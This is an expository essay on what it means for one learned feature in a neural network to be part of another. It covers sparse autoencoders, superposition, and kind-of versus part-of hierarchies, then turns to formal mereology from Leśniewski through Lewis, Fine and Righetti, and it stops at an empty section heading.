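# What it means for one learned concept to be part of another inside a neural network

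## Features, concepts and two kinds of hierarchy

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes its concepts in by hand, so interpretability researchers try to find out which concepts a trained network has learned and how it uses them. Their basic notion is the feature, a unit of the network's internal activity that they treat as standing for one concept, such as dogs, wheels or positive sentiment. Researchers often talk as if features had parts, reporting that a broad feature splits into narrower ones, that a concept is composed of simpler concepts, or that a network's features form a hierarchy. The word "part" covers several different relations in these reports, and a result that supports one may not support the others.

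### Activations and directions

A network passes its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, which measures how strongly it responds to that input. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a vector, a list of d numbers that one can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space.

Some neurons roughly stand for one concept, as researchers hoped all of them would. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected neurons in language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned from single neurons to directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and the further the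 activation vector extends along it, the more active the feature it represents.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions of this kind. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split it into two claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Linear representation means that the activation vector for a text is a weighted sum, z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where each a is a fixed vector for one concept and each z is how strongly the text expresses that concept. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a probe, a vector b whose dot product with the activation vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) recovers z.

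The vector a network writes to store a concept can differ from the vector a probe uses to read it. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with 2 units of cat and 3 of happy gives the activations (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) returns 5 − 3 = 2, the correct value for cat, and the probe (0, 1) returns 3, the correct value for happy. Both readings are exact even though the stored vectors are 45 degrees apart, because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's stored vector. "The cat vector" can therefore mean either the written vector or the probe, and the claim that one concept's vector contains another's is ambiguous until we specify which kind we mean.

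There is good evidence for the hypothesis that neural networks represent concepts as linear directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from arithmetic on word vectors, where king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen, to directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal that researchers can both read off and use to change a model's output. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the hypothesis does not guarantee that each concept has its own direction at right angles to all the others.

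### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model needs far more concepts than that. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activation space has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. A model can represent this many concepts by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, because the number of such directions that can fit grows exponentially with d. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

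When a network stores more features than it has neurons, a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, and any given sentence expresses only a small fraction of the concepts a model has learned. If k features are active, none with a strength above 1, and each disturbs the probe by less than ε/k, then the total error stays below ε. From this, Garg and colleagues derive that a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read every combination of k of them. They also prove that the number of neurons cannot be much smaller.

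That is a guarantee for the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that k log m dimensions are enough if the directions are random and a given combination only has to be readable with high probability. For a million features with twenty active at once, an allowed error of half a unit and a one per cent chance of failure, the bound is about 3,060 dimensions.

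Real features are not arranged at random. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions. The resulting interference helps when the two concepts occur together, as they usually do, but is unhelpful for "Christmas in July". Two vectors may therefore be close only because their concepts often occur together, so closeness alone does not show that one concept is part of the other.

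### How a sparse autoencoder works

With features overlapping like this, nobody can read them off neuron by neuron. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to pull them apart. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of numbers f, which is usually much longer than x. It uses a simple function σ, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of f by a fixed direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. These columns are the dictionary, and each entry of f measures how active its direction is.

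Training aims to make x̂ close to x and most entries of f zero. In the version that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a number λ sets the relative weight of these two aims. Both are needed because an SAE trained only for closeness could pass its input through unchanged, while one trained only for sparsity could produce an f that has nothing to do with the original activations.

Researchers then collect the inputs on which a given entry of f is large and name the direction after what those inputs have in common, though the name is a hypothesis. How the learned directions relate to human concepts is still an open question, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats as important.

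### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" is ambiguous, which affects claims that one feature is part of another. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone, such as whether it is about dogs, which exists whether or not any model computes it. For Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a feature is a subspace, a region of the network's internal space spanned by one or more directions, and whether it means anything is a separate empirical question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, resolve the ambiguity with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing (a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activity), and the content, which is what it represents.

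The parts of a representation need not match the parts of what it represents. The written word "car" is part of "carpet", but a car is not part of a carpet. A wheel is part of a car, but the word "wheel" is not part of the word "car".

If someone reports that the concept "wheel" is part of the concept "car" in a certain network, they may mean that the car vector is a sum and the wheel vector is one of its terms. One would test this by decomposing the car vector.

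It may instead be a claim about content, namely that the network represents wheels as parts of cars. That could be true even if the wheel and car vectors were perpendicular and the knowledge of how they relate was stored elsewhere in the weights. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested language models for this kind of knowledge in three ways. They asked the models questions, compared the probability of sentences like "The wheel is a part of the car" with that of the reversed sentences, and searched the models' word vectors for a parthood direction. The knowledge they found was partial. The parts of particular classes of object lay in coherent regions of the space, but the vectors did not seem to encode a general part–whole relation. The models they tested are well behind today's, so the result is weak evidence about what current models know, and the method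 is the more lasting contribution.

The statement that the wheel feature is part of the car feature may also be a claim about activity alone, meaning that the wheel feature is active only when the car feature is. A photograph of a bicycle is enough to refute this claim, because it activates the wheel feature without the car feature, but it doesn't refute the claims about vectors and content.

### Kind-of and part-of

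Concepts can form two kinds of hierarchy. In a kind-of hierarchy, spaniel is under dog and dog is under animal. Every spaniel is a dog, so what is true of dogs in general is also true of spaniels, with some exceptions. In a part-of hierarchy, spoke is under wheel and wheel is under car. A wheel is not a car, so what is true of cars, such as having an engine, need not be true of wheels.

In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, a study of how English speakers use "part of", Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) remark that nobody is tempted to say "A wheel is a kind of car." The distinction between parts and kinds is less clear for activities and abstract nouns. Frying, for example, can be seen as a part of cooking or a type of it. English speakers can even use "part of" to mean "kind of", as in Proietti and Lenci's example, "The dog is part of the mammals."

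The two hierarchies should produce different patterns of activity in a network. A picture of a dog is a picture of an animal, so when a dog feature is active, an animal feature should be active too. A picture of a car usually shows wheels, so when a car feature is active, a wheel feature should usually be active too. The implication runs up the hierarchy in the first case, from the specific concept to the general one, and down it in the second, from the whole to the part.

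Work on SAEs does not always distinguish the two kinds of hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, place both in a single ordering from general to specific. Their parent–child relation includes tennis as a kind of sport and the tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, and they require the parent to be active whenever the child is. This rule suits "tennis racket" because the child's name includes the parent's. It suits "racket" less well because squash players also use rackets, as Grandien and colleagues point out. If wheel were treated as a child of car, the rule would count every bicycle as an error, since a bicycle has wheels but is not a car.

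The layers of an image network also form a hierarchy, in which early layers detect edges and later ones respond to more complex patterns. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes this from a true part–whole hierarchy. For example, a house consists of a roof and walls, and the walls may contain windows and a door. The network has to identify each of these as a separate object in the particular scene. A detector for complex patterns may depend on detectors for edges without the network representing which window belongs to which house.

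One concept can belong to both hierarchies. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) gives the example of a hooked beak, which is part of a bird and also defines a type of bird. He wanted one vector to represent both hierarchies. For kinds, he imagines the vector's entries running from very general to very specific, so that all mammals have similar values in the general entries, and Indian and African elephants differ only in fairly specific ones. But GLOM, the hypothetical vision system he describes, already uses sections of the vector for the levels of parts and wholes. He therefore proposes dividing the vector first by part–whole level, and then dividing each section by generality. "Hooked" can then be a specific value in the section for the beak, while the type of bird it marks is a specific value in the section for the bird.

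### Six sorts of part

"Part of" covers several relations, even when "kind of" is excluded. Winston and colleagues distinguish six, using three tests: whether the part's function fixes where it must sit in the whole, as with a handle; whether the part is the same sort of thing as the whole, as a slice of pie is still pie; and whether the part can, in principle, be separated from the whole.

| Sort of part | Examples | Function fixes its place | Same sort of thing as the whole | Separable |
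|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle and cup, pedal and bike | yes | no | yes |
| Member of a collection | tree and forest, ship and fleet | no | no | yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice and pie, grain and salt | no | yes | yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel and bike, gin and martini | no | no | no |
| Feature of an activity | paying and shopping, dating and adolescence | yes | no | no |
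| Place in an area | Everglades and Florida, oasis and desert | no | yes | no |

The number six is not fixed. In a study published a year later, the same researchers (Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston, 1988) asked people to sort examples and name the relations. They found three main types, one of which had eight subtypes.

More importantly, mixing the sorts of parthood makes an inference invalid. Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but his arm is not part of the department, because the arm is a component and Simpson is a member. Winston and colleagues hold that parthood is always transitive if one keeps to a single sense, and transitivity is one of the rules of formal theories of parthood. In interpretability, a neuron may be part of the wheel feature, and a wheel is part of a car, but it would be the same mistake to conclude that the neuron is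 part of a car.

### Four relations behind one word

When researchers say that one learned concept is part of another, they may mean any of four relations. Which concept counts as the part can depend on which relation they mean.

- Inclusion of cases: every input that activates the dog feature also activates the animal feature. Dog is the part, because its cases lie among animal's cases.
- Component of a vector: the dog vector is the animal vector plus something specific to dogs. Now animal is the part and dog the whole.
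- Constituent filling a role: in a network's record of "the dog chased the cat", dog fills the role of chaser and cat the role of chased. Both are parts of the whole thought, and swapping them gives a different thought with the same parts.
- Shared neurons and effects: some of the same neurons carry wheel and car, or a change to one feature alters what the other does. This shows at most that the two overlap, that is, have a part in common. For wheel to be part of car, everything that belongs to wheel would have to belong to car as well.

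All four assume that there are definite features to relate, but the network may not determine what those features are. The researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary, and a larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one of these divisions, and they question whether a "One True Decomposition" exists. Similarly, biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Joshi and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion on statistical grounds. The evidence from an SAE supports the claim that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, but doesn't establish that it is the only such set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature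 basis.

If that is right, "spaniel is part of dog" may depend on the size of the dictionary as much as on the network. But evidence that doesn't single out one description can still rule out most of them, and Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what all the remaining descriptions have in common. A part relation has a fair claim to be a fact about the network if it appears in every dictionary that fits the activations well, but not if it appears at one dictionary size and vanishes at the next.

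## What formal theories of parthood require

Two features in a network can be related without one being part of the other. Philosophers have debated since antiquity what makes a relation count as parthood. Mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes, states their answers as axioms. Stanisław Leśniewski gave the theory an exact form in 1916, and in 1940 Henry Leonard and Nelson Goodman published the version that made it widely known.

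The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), in its 2026 revision, uses "part" for any portion of a thing, such as the handle of a mug, the left half of a cake or the first act of a play. Its examples also include parts of things that are not physical, such as rationality as a part of personhood and the letter "m" as a part of the word "mereology". It leaves open whether clay is part of a statue or a goalkeeper part of a team, because many philosophers think that constitution and membership are not parthood. Two of the six sorts of part that Winston and colleagues distinguished, stuff and membership, are therefore in dispute.

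### The axioms on a wine glass

A wine glass has a base, a stem and a bowl. Suppose these three pieces are atoms, meaning they have no smaller parts. Under classical mereology, the strongest of the standard theories, there are then seven things: the base, the stem, the bowl, the base-and-stem, the stem-and-bowl, the base-and-bowl, and the whole glass.

Pxy means that x is part of y. If x is part of y but is not y itself, x is a proper part of y, written PPxy. If some z is part of both x and y, then x and y overlap, written Oxy. The base-and-stem overlaps the stem-and-bowl because the stem is part of both, but the base and the bowl do not overlap.

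In the symbols below, ∃ means "there is some", ∀ "for every", ¬ "not", ∧ "and", → "if … then" and ↔ "if and only if". The letter φ stands for any condition, such as being either the base or the bowl.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | In the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Everything is part of itself. | Pxx | The stem is part of the stem. |
| Antisymmetry | No two things are part of each other. | (Pxy ∧ Pyx) → x = y | The stem is part of the glass, so the glass is not part of the stem. |
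| Transitivity | A part of a part is part of the whole. | (Pxy ∧ Pyz) → Pxz | The base is part of the base-and-stem, which is part of the glass, so the base is part of the glass. |
| Weak supplementation | A thing with a proper part has another part that does not overlap the first. | PPxy → ∃z(Pzy ∧ ¬Ozx) | The base-and-stem is a proper part of the glass, and the bowl is the rest. |
| Strong supplementation | If y is not part of x, then y has a part that does not overlap x. | ¬Pyx → ∃z(Pzy ∧ ¬Ozx) | The stem-and-bowl is not part of the base-and-stem, and the bowl lies outside it. |
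| Extensionality | Composite things with the same proper parts are the same thing. | (∃zPPzx ∧ ∀z(PPzx ↔ PPzy)) → x = y | Only one thing has exactly the base and the stem as its proper parts. |
| Unrestricted fusion | If anything meets a condition, there is a whole that has everything meeting it as a part and no part that fails to overlap them. | ∃wφw → ∃z(∀w(φw → Pwz) ∧ ∀v(Pvz → ∃w(φw ∧ Ovw))) | The base and the bowl have a fusion, although they do not touch. |

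Nicholas Rescher objected to reflexivity because biologists use "part" for the functional subunits of an organism, and no organism is a subunit of itself. His objection makes little difference to the theory, because anyone who dislikes the convention can work with proper parts instead. Antisymmetry is more controversial. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a statue and the clay that constitutes it are distinct but part of each other. Most philosophers reject her view, either because they think the statue is the clay or because they deny that constitution is parthood.

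### What a part leaves over

The first three axioms describe an ordering, and many orderings have nothing to do with parts. If the world contained only the base and the base-and-stem, all three axioms would hold, but the base-and-stem would have a single proper part, and nothing would account for the difference between the two. Weak supplementation rules this out by requiring another proper part that doesn't overlap the first. In the whole glass, the stem-and-bowl doesn't meet this requirement for the base-and-stem, because taking away the base-and-stem also takes away the stem.

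Some philosophers reject even this principle. Franz Brentano held that Socrates is a proper part of sitting Socrates, although nothing needs to be added to Socrates for him to sit. Kit Fine points out that one might regard Socrates as a proper part of the set whose only member is Socrates, although that set has no other part to make up the difference. Concepts raise similar doubts. Removing "man" from "bachelor" leaves "unmarried", but it is hard to name a concept that is left after removing "colour" from "red".

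Extensionality follows from strong supplementation and antisymmetry. Suppose that two composite things, x and y, have the same proper parts, and that x is not part of y. By strong supplementation, x has a part z that does not overlap y. This z cannot be a proper part of x, because every proper part of x is also part of y. It cannot be x itself either, because x and y overlap in their shared proper parts. So x must be part of y. The same reasoning shows that y is part of x, so by antisymmetry x and y are identical.

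Weak supplementation is not enough for this proof. Under the weak axiom, two different wholes could each have the base and the stem as their only proper parts, because each piece supplements the other. This case violates the strong axiom, because neither whole is part of the other even though every part of each overlaps the other.

Words seem to be different wholes with the same parts, since "evil" and "vile" have the same letters. Defenders of extensionality reply that two inscriptions of these words contain different bits of ink. If someone writes the four letters in a circle, so that a reader can read either word by starting at the e or the v, there is only one inscription with two readings. Defenders can also deny that words, considered as abstract objects, are composed of letters. The reply about ink helps less with thoughts, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog"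 have the same constituents however many times anyone thinks them.

The axioms in the table make up classical mereology, though they are not all independent. Alfred Tarski derived the whole theory from transitivity and the principle that any one or more things have exactly one fusion. Every choice of one or more atoms then gives exactly one thing, so n atoms give 2ⁿ − 1 things, which is 7 for three atoms and 1,023 for ten. These things have the same structure as the non-empty subsets of a set. Nothing corresponds to the empty set, because a null thing that was part of everything would make any two things overlap, so no proper part could leave a remainder.

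### When some things make up a further thing

Unrestricted fusion is the most disputed axiom. Peter van Inwagen asked under what conditions some things make up a further thing, and called this the special composition question. The answer can be always, never or sometimes. For the three pieces of the glass, "always" gives seven things, "never" gives three, and "sometimes" gives a number in between. For example, if the base and the bowl don't make up anything because they don't touch, there are six things, and every axiom in the table except fusion still holds.

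The answer "sometimes" is closest to common sense, but it needs a condition for when things compose a whole. Requiring contact is too strict, since the two pieces of a bikini don't touch, nor do the dot and stem of the letter "i". If physical objects are swarms of separate particles, requiring contact would rule out nearly all of them. Van Inwagen's condition is that the activity of the parts must constitute a life, which implies that cats exist but wine glasses don't.

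David Lewis argued that no condition could determine when things compose a further thing and when they don't. Suppose the cells of a human body, which start less than a nanometre from their neighbours, were gradually moved apart until a kilometre separated them. By common sense, they compose something at the start and nothing at the end. A sharp cut-off at some distance would be arbitrary. A vague one would mean that at some distances it is neither true nor false that a further thing exists, and Lewis held that existence can't be vague in this way. He concluded that things either always compose something or never do. Ned Markosian avoids this conclusion by holding that which things compose something is a brute fact, with no further explanation.

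Lewis held that any things whatsoever have a fusion, even part of a trout and part of a turkey. He thought this harmless because a fusion is nothing over and above its parts, just as a six-pack of beer is not a seventh item alongside the six cans. But if any two concepts have a fusion, we learn nothing by finding that "wheel" and "Tuesday" have one. It would be informative to find that a mind or a network treats a particular fusion as a unit.

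Philosophers call the answer "never" mereological nihilism. If it is right, each thing is part of itself and of nothing else, so parthood is just identity. This relation satisfies every axiom in the table except fusion, mostly because there are no proper parts for the axioms to apply to. A relation can therefore pass most of the formal tests without describing any structure.

All the standard axioms also assume that x either is or is not part of y. A cat's loose whisker casts doubt on this, because it is neither clearly part of the cat nor clearly separate from it. One response is that the cat's name is vague and could refer equally well to any of several slightly different lumps of matter, each with definite parts. Another is that the cat itself has indefinite parts. Only the second response requires changing the theory.

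### Atoms and endless division

The axioms in the table leave open whether division ever ends. Atomism adds that everything has atoms as parts. The opposite axiom is that everything has a proper part, so there are no atoms. Lewis called such endlessly divisible matter "gunk". A line illustrates this if only its stretches count as parts, not its points, because every stretch contains a shorter one. Classical mereology is consistent with either axiom, and also with a mixed world in which some things have atoms as parts and others do not.

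Every finite list of concepts contains some with no proper parts on the list, because division among finitely many things must stop. A longer list might divide these concepts, so they are not necessarily basic. In an infinite world, even if everything is made of atoms (things with no proper parts), some sequences of smaller and smaller parts may never reach one. For example, the set of whole numbers above 10 includes the set of those above 11, which includes the set of those above 12, and so on forever, although each set consists of single numbers.

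Atoms simplify the question of identity, because in classical mereology two things made of exactly the same atoms are the same thing. Without atoms, a similar test sometimes works at a chosen level of detail. Peter Simons calls one kind of thing, B, a base for another kind, A, if every A contains at least one B and no two As contain exactly the same Bs. Bricks can be a base for brick walls, although each brick has smaller parts.

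### Hydrogen four times over

The axioms were designed for no particular subject, but they fit some abstract things badly. The best-known case comes from Lewis's 1986 paper *Against structural universals*. A universal is a property that many things can share, and a structural universal is one that a thing has because its parts have certain properties and stand in certain relations. The universal methane is an example. Each methane molecule has one carbon atom and four hydrogen atoms, so the universal methane seems to have the universal carbon as a part once and the universal hydrogen as a part four times. But there is only one universal hydrogen, and in classical mereology one thing cannot be part of another more than once.

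The difficulty is that fusing y with one of its parts just gives y, so adding hydrogen to something that already contains it changes nothing. In *Abelian Mereology*, Cotnoir (2015) gives the example of water, H₂O, and hydrogen peroxide, H₂O₂. Their universals would both be the fusion of hydrogen and oxygen, and so would be identical. By the same reasoning, "stared" and "starred" would be the same word. Lewis concluded that there are no structural universals, because the alternative to classical mereology was an unexplained kind of composition that he called magic.

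Everyday concepts raise the same problem. *Representing Mereological Relations in Weighted Description Logics* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2022) defines a bicycle by giving 5 points each for having a frame, a handlebar grip and a wheel, with a threshold of 15. An object with a frame, a grip and only one wheel therefore qualifies. The paper fixes this by replacing the 5 points for a wheel with 2.5 for having at least two wheels and 2.5 for having at most two, so the one-wheeled object scores 12.5. The definition has to state the number of wheels because listing "wheel" twice would not record it. Arrangement is harder to add. The paper includes a drawing of a rearranged bicycle that has the same parts and connections as a real one but is not a bicycle.

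In *Having a Part Twice Over* (2013), Karen Bennett replies to Lewis by separating a role from its occupant. A whole has parthood slots, and x is part of y if x fills one of y's slots. Methane has five slots. Carbon fills one and hydrogen fills the other four, so hydrogen is a single thing that is part of methane four times.

Bennett's theory can miscount parts of parts. One of her axioms gives a whole all the slots of whatever fills its slots. If methane has four slots filled by hydrogen, and hydrogen has one slot for an electron, methane inherits that same slot all four times, so it gets only one electron from hydrogen instead of four. *From slot mereology to a mereology of slots* (Tarbouriech, Vieu and colleagues, 2024) addresses such counting problems by allowing part–whole relations between slots. Cotnoir objects that Bennett has no account of fusion. Given two things, a and b, there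 are six ways to fill a whole with three slots using both, from aab to bba, and her theory doesn't determine which is the sum of a and b.

In *Bennett on Parts Twice Over*, Fisher raises a different objection, that slots can't explain the difference between the universals butane and isobutane. Both have four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, but the atoms are joined differently. Slots record how often carbon and hydrogen occur, but not what is attached to what.

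Cotnoir's own proposal uses multisets, which are like sets except that they record how many times each member occurs. Water becomes {H, H, O} and hydrogen peroxide {H, H, O, O}, so the first is a proper part of the second. Multisets can be combined by taking the larger count of each member, so that {a, a, b} and {b, b} give {a, a, b, b}, or by adding the counts, which gives {a, a, b, b, b}. Weak supplementation fails, because {a} is a proper part of {a, a} but the remainder is also {a}, which overlaps it. Multisets also can't distinguish butane from isobutane, which have the same number of each atom.

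Other philosophers reject Lewis's choice between classical mereology and magic. Hawley (2010), in *Mereology, Modality and Magic*, offers an account of structural universals, and Peter Forrest's *The mereology of structural universals* builds them with three operations on universals. One is ordinary conjunction. Another merges two places in a relation, turning "x admires y" into "x admires x". The third corresponds to "there is something such that", and turns "x admires y" into "x admires someone". With operations like these, one can describe how atoms are joined as well as how many there are, but the operations are much closer to logic than to adding parts.

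### Many ways of composing

Kit Fine argues in *Towards a Theory of Part* (2010) that there are many basic ways of being a part, each arising from a different operation for composing a whole. He defines parthood in terms of these operations. A thing is a component of a whole if applying the operation to it, perhaps together with other things, yields the whole. It is a part if a chain of such steps connects it to the whole.

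Fine sorts the operations that compose wholes from parts by which of four principles they satisfy. Under collapse, composing a single thing gives back that thing. Under the other three, the whole does not depend on how the components are grouped (leveling), whether any are repeated (absorption), or what order they are in (permutation).

| Operation | Collapse | Leveling | Absorption | Permutation |
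|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Forming a set | no | no | yes | yes |
| Forming a string of letters | yes | yes | no | no |
| Forming a sequence | no | no | no | no |

Sets violate collapse, because {a} is not a, and leveling, because {{a}, b} is not {a, b}. In a string of letters, unlike a fusion, repetition and order matter, so "stared" is not "starred" and "evil" is not "vile". On this view, the fusion of some letters and the word they spell are both genuine wholes with those letters as parts. Extensionality is true of fusions and false of strings, and we don't need to choose between them. For methane we would want an operation that obeys every principle except absorption, as Cotnoir's method of adding counts does.

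The four principles do not fully determine each operation. Cotnoir observes that even all four together, which fusion satisfies, do not seem to imply weak supplementation, and he mentions the numbers from 0 to 1 as a structure that satisfies them without being a model of classical mereology. If composing numbers means taking the largest of them, then repetition, order and grouping make no difference, and composing a single number gives that number. By Fine's definition, 0.5 is then part of 0.7, since the larger of the two is 0.7. But every part of 0.7 overlaps 0.5, so there is no remainder and weak supplementation fails. An operation can therefore satisfy all four principles while giving only an ordering of more and less.

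Koslicki (2007), in *Towards a Neo-Aristotelian Mereology*, objects that the 1999 version of Fine's theory introduces too many primitive part relations. The objection also has some force against the later version, because if every operation has its own sort of part, calling something a part conveys little until one names the operation.

### Concepts as bundles of features

In *The Mereology of Concepts*, Righetti (2024) applies Fine's approach to human concepts. She assumes that a concept is a bundle of features, such as having legs or being sweet, and asks what sort of part a feature is. Her answer depends on two operations, one that forms a concept from features and one that combines finished concepts.

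Forming a concept can involve using another concept as a feature. The concept of a car includes being a vehicle, and being a vehicle includes being a machine for transport. Replacing "vehicle" with its own features leaves the concept of a car unchanged, so leveling holds. Righetti finds that the other three principles hold too, which makes concept formation similar to fusion. Here "vehicle" is the part and "car" is the whole, even though there are more vehicles than cars.

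Combining concepts works differently because the result can lack features of the original concepts. For example, cars are mostly for transporting people, but a car bomb is not. Similarly, keeping people company is a feature of pets but hardly describes a pet fish. Righetti concludes that collapse and absorption hold for combination, while leveling and permutation fail. Permutation fails because order matters. A tool weapon is primarily a weapon, while a weapon tool is primarily a tool. Leveling fails because incompatible features drop out, so the result depends on how the concepts are grouped. Suppose three concepts have the features [1, 2], [3, 4] and [2, 4], and that features 1 and 4 cancel each other. Combining all three at once removes both and leaves [2, 3]. Combining the first two and then adding the third gives [2, 3, 4], because the third concept brings back feature 4 after feature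 1 has been removed.

Righetti calls her paper a preliminary exploration, and its verdict on concept formation depends heavily on its assumptions. Permutation holds because she treats the features as an unordered list. Absorption brings back Lewis's problem, because a bicycle concept formed from a frame and two wheels would be the same as one formed from a frame and one wheel. The distinction between the two operations is more convincing than the claim that either is simple, because the examples in which inheritance fails involve combinations, not definitions.

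Concepts also change. People now describe marriage by different features than they did two centuries ago, and Righetti warns that a purely extensional test of identity could mislead in such cases. Physical objects raise the same difficulty. A cat survives the loss of its tail, for example, and philosophers often respond by comparing parts only at a given time. Righetti suggests that some concepts keep a core of essential features while the rest vary. For example, games have always been activities. She compares such concepts to a rock band that can replace every member except the singer.

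The bundle view assumes that parts come before wholes. In *The Mereology of Representation*, Leech finds both this order and its reverse in Kant. A concept depends on its parts, but an intuition (a representation of a particular thing) is prior to its parts. If some representations are like intuitions in this respect, one can divide them into parts without finding what they were built from.

### Branch, tree and forest

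Some philosophers think parthood is not transitive, because a part of a part does not always seem to be part of the whole. A branch is part of a tree, and the tree is part of a forest, but people hesitate to say that the branch is part of the forest. Likewise, a door's handle seems not to be part of the house, and Simpson's arm seems not to be part of his department.

The usual defence of transitivity is that each counterexample relies on a relation narrower than parthood. A handle has a function in the door and the door has a function in the house, but the handle has no function of its own in the house, so "functional part" is not transitive. The handle may still be part of the house in the broad sense, as someone buying the house with its doors would assume. Similarly, the branch lies within the forest without being one of its members.

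This defence works well for houses and forests, where the broad relation is easy to find, but less well for thoughts. Bertrand Russell held that Mount Etna itself is a constituent of the proposition that Etna is higher than Vesuvius. Gottlob Frege objected that each piece of solidified lava in the mountain would then be part of the proposition too, which is absurd. There is no obvious broader relation that puts the lava inside the proposition, but one can reject Russell's view, deny that a constituent is a part, or give up transitivity.

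Righetti faces the same choice with pet fish. The features of "pet" are part of "pet", and "pet" is part of "pet fish", but some features of "pet" are not part of "pet fish". She still treats features as parts, but says that a feature is part of a concept in a different sense from the one in which a concept is part of a compound. This defence is reasonable, but it means that one cannot infer a compound's features by following a chain of parts.

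Some useful relations are never transitive. Sacco and colleagues define an immediate part as a proper part with nothing between it and the whole. The spokes are an immediate part of the wheel, and the wheel is an immediate part of the bicycle, so the spokes cannot be an immediate part of the bicycle because the wheel is in between. Diagrams of hierarchies usually show only immediate parts, so a missing line between the top and the bottom is not evidence against the transitivity of parthood in general.

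### Six questions for a claim of parthood

Someone who claims that one learned concept is part of another should be able to answer these questions:

- Which concept is the part? If each turns out to be part of the other, are they one concept?
- Does the relation carry through a chain? It may fail to if it allows exceptions. Suppose that nine of A's ten cases are also cases of B, and that 90 of B's 100 cases are also cases of C. The nine cases that A shares with B may all be among the ten that B does not share with C.
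- What is left of the whole without the part, and does the remainder overlap the part?
- Do the same parts always give the same whole, or do number, order and arrangement matter?
- Which combinations count as further concepts, and what excludes the others?
- Are there concepts with no parts, and do they remain undivided when the researcher uses a larger dictionary?

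## Parthood as inclusion of cases

If parthood is inclusion of cases, the more specific concept is the part, so "dog" is part of "animal". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of inclusion to define a hierarchy of features, in which the child never activates without the parent.

This view treats a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the Platonic view, on which a concept exists independently of its instances. They adopt the set view because it matches interpretability researchers' practice of naming a feature after the inputs that activate it.

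### Counting cases

Inclusion is easy to measure. Suppose a comma feature activates on 1,000 tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) in a sample of text, and a punctuation feature activates on 980 of those. The coverage is 0.98, so a researcher who uses a threshold of 0.95 will count the comma feature as a child of the punctuation feature.

Exact inclusion also has the formal properties of parthood. Every set includes itself, two sets that include each other are the same set, and if A includes B and B includes C, then A includes C. The non-empty subsets of a set also satisfy the other classical axioms. Supplementation requires that a whole with a proper part have another part that doesn't overlap the first. If we remove the comma from a set of four punctuation marks, for example, the remaining three form such a part. The fusion of any of these subsets is their union.

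When coverage is below 100 per cent, inclusion need not carry through a chain. Most cases of A can be cases of B, and most cases of B can be cases of C, without most cases of A being cases of C. Concepts with the same cases also count as one concept, even if they differ in meaning. If the animals in a sample that have a heart are exactly the ones that have kidneys, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are each part of the other, and so identical. A sample that included an animal with only one of these organs would separate them, so claims about inclusion are relative to a sample of inputs.

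Zhang, Lin and colleagues use sets to define three terms that researchers often use loosely. Here C is the set of inputs to which a human concept applies, and θ is the set of inputs that activate a feature.

- Hierarchy: C₁ is below C₂ if C₁ is a proper subset of C₂. Ideally, the matching features are nested in the same way, with θ₁ inside θ₂.
- Feature splitting: a broad feature's set θ is approximately the union of θ₁, …, θᵣ, the sets of several narrower features that barely overlap.
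- Feature absorption: C₁ is below C₂, but some inputs in C₁ fail to activate the feature for C₂.

In feature splitting, the broad feature in a small dictionary is the fusion of narrower features in a larger one. The larger dictionary may not contain the broad feature itself.

### Categories as unions of regions

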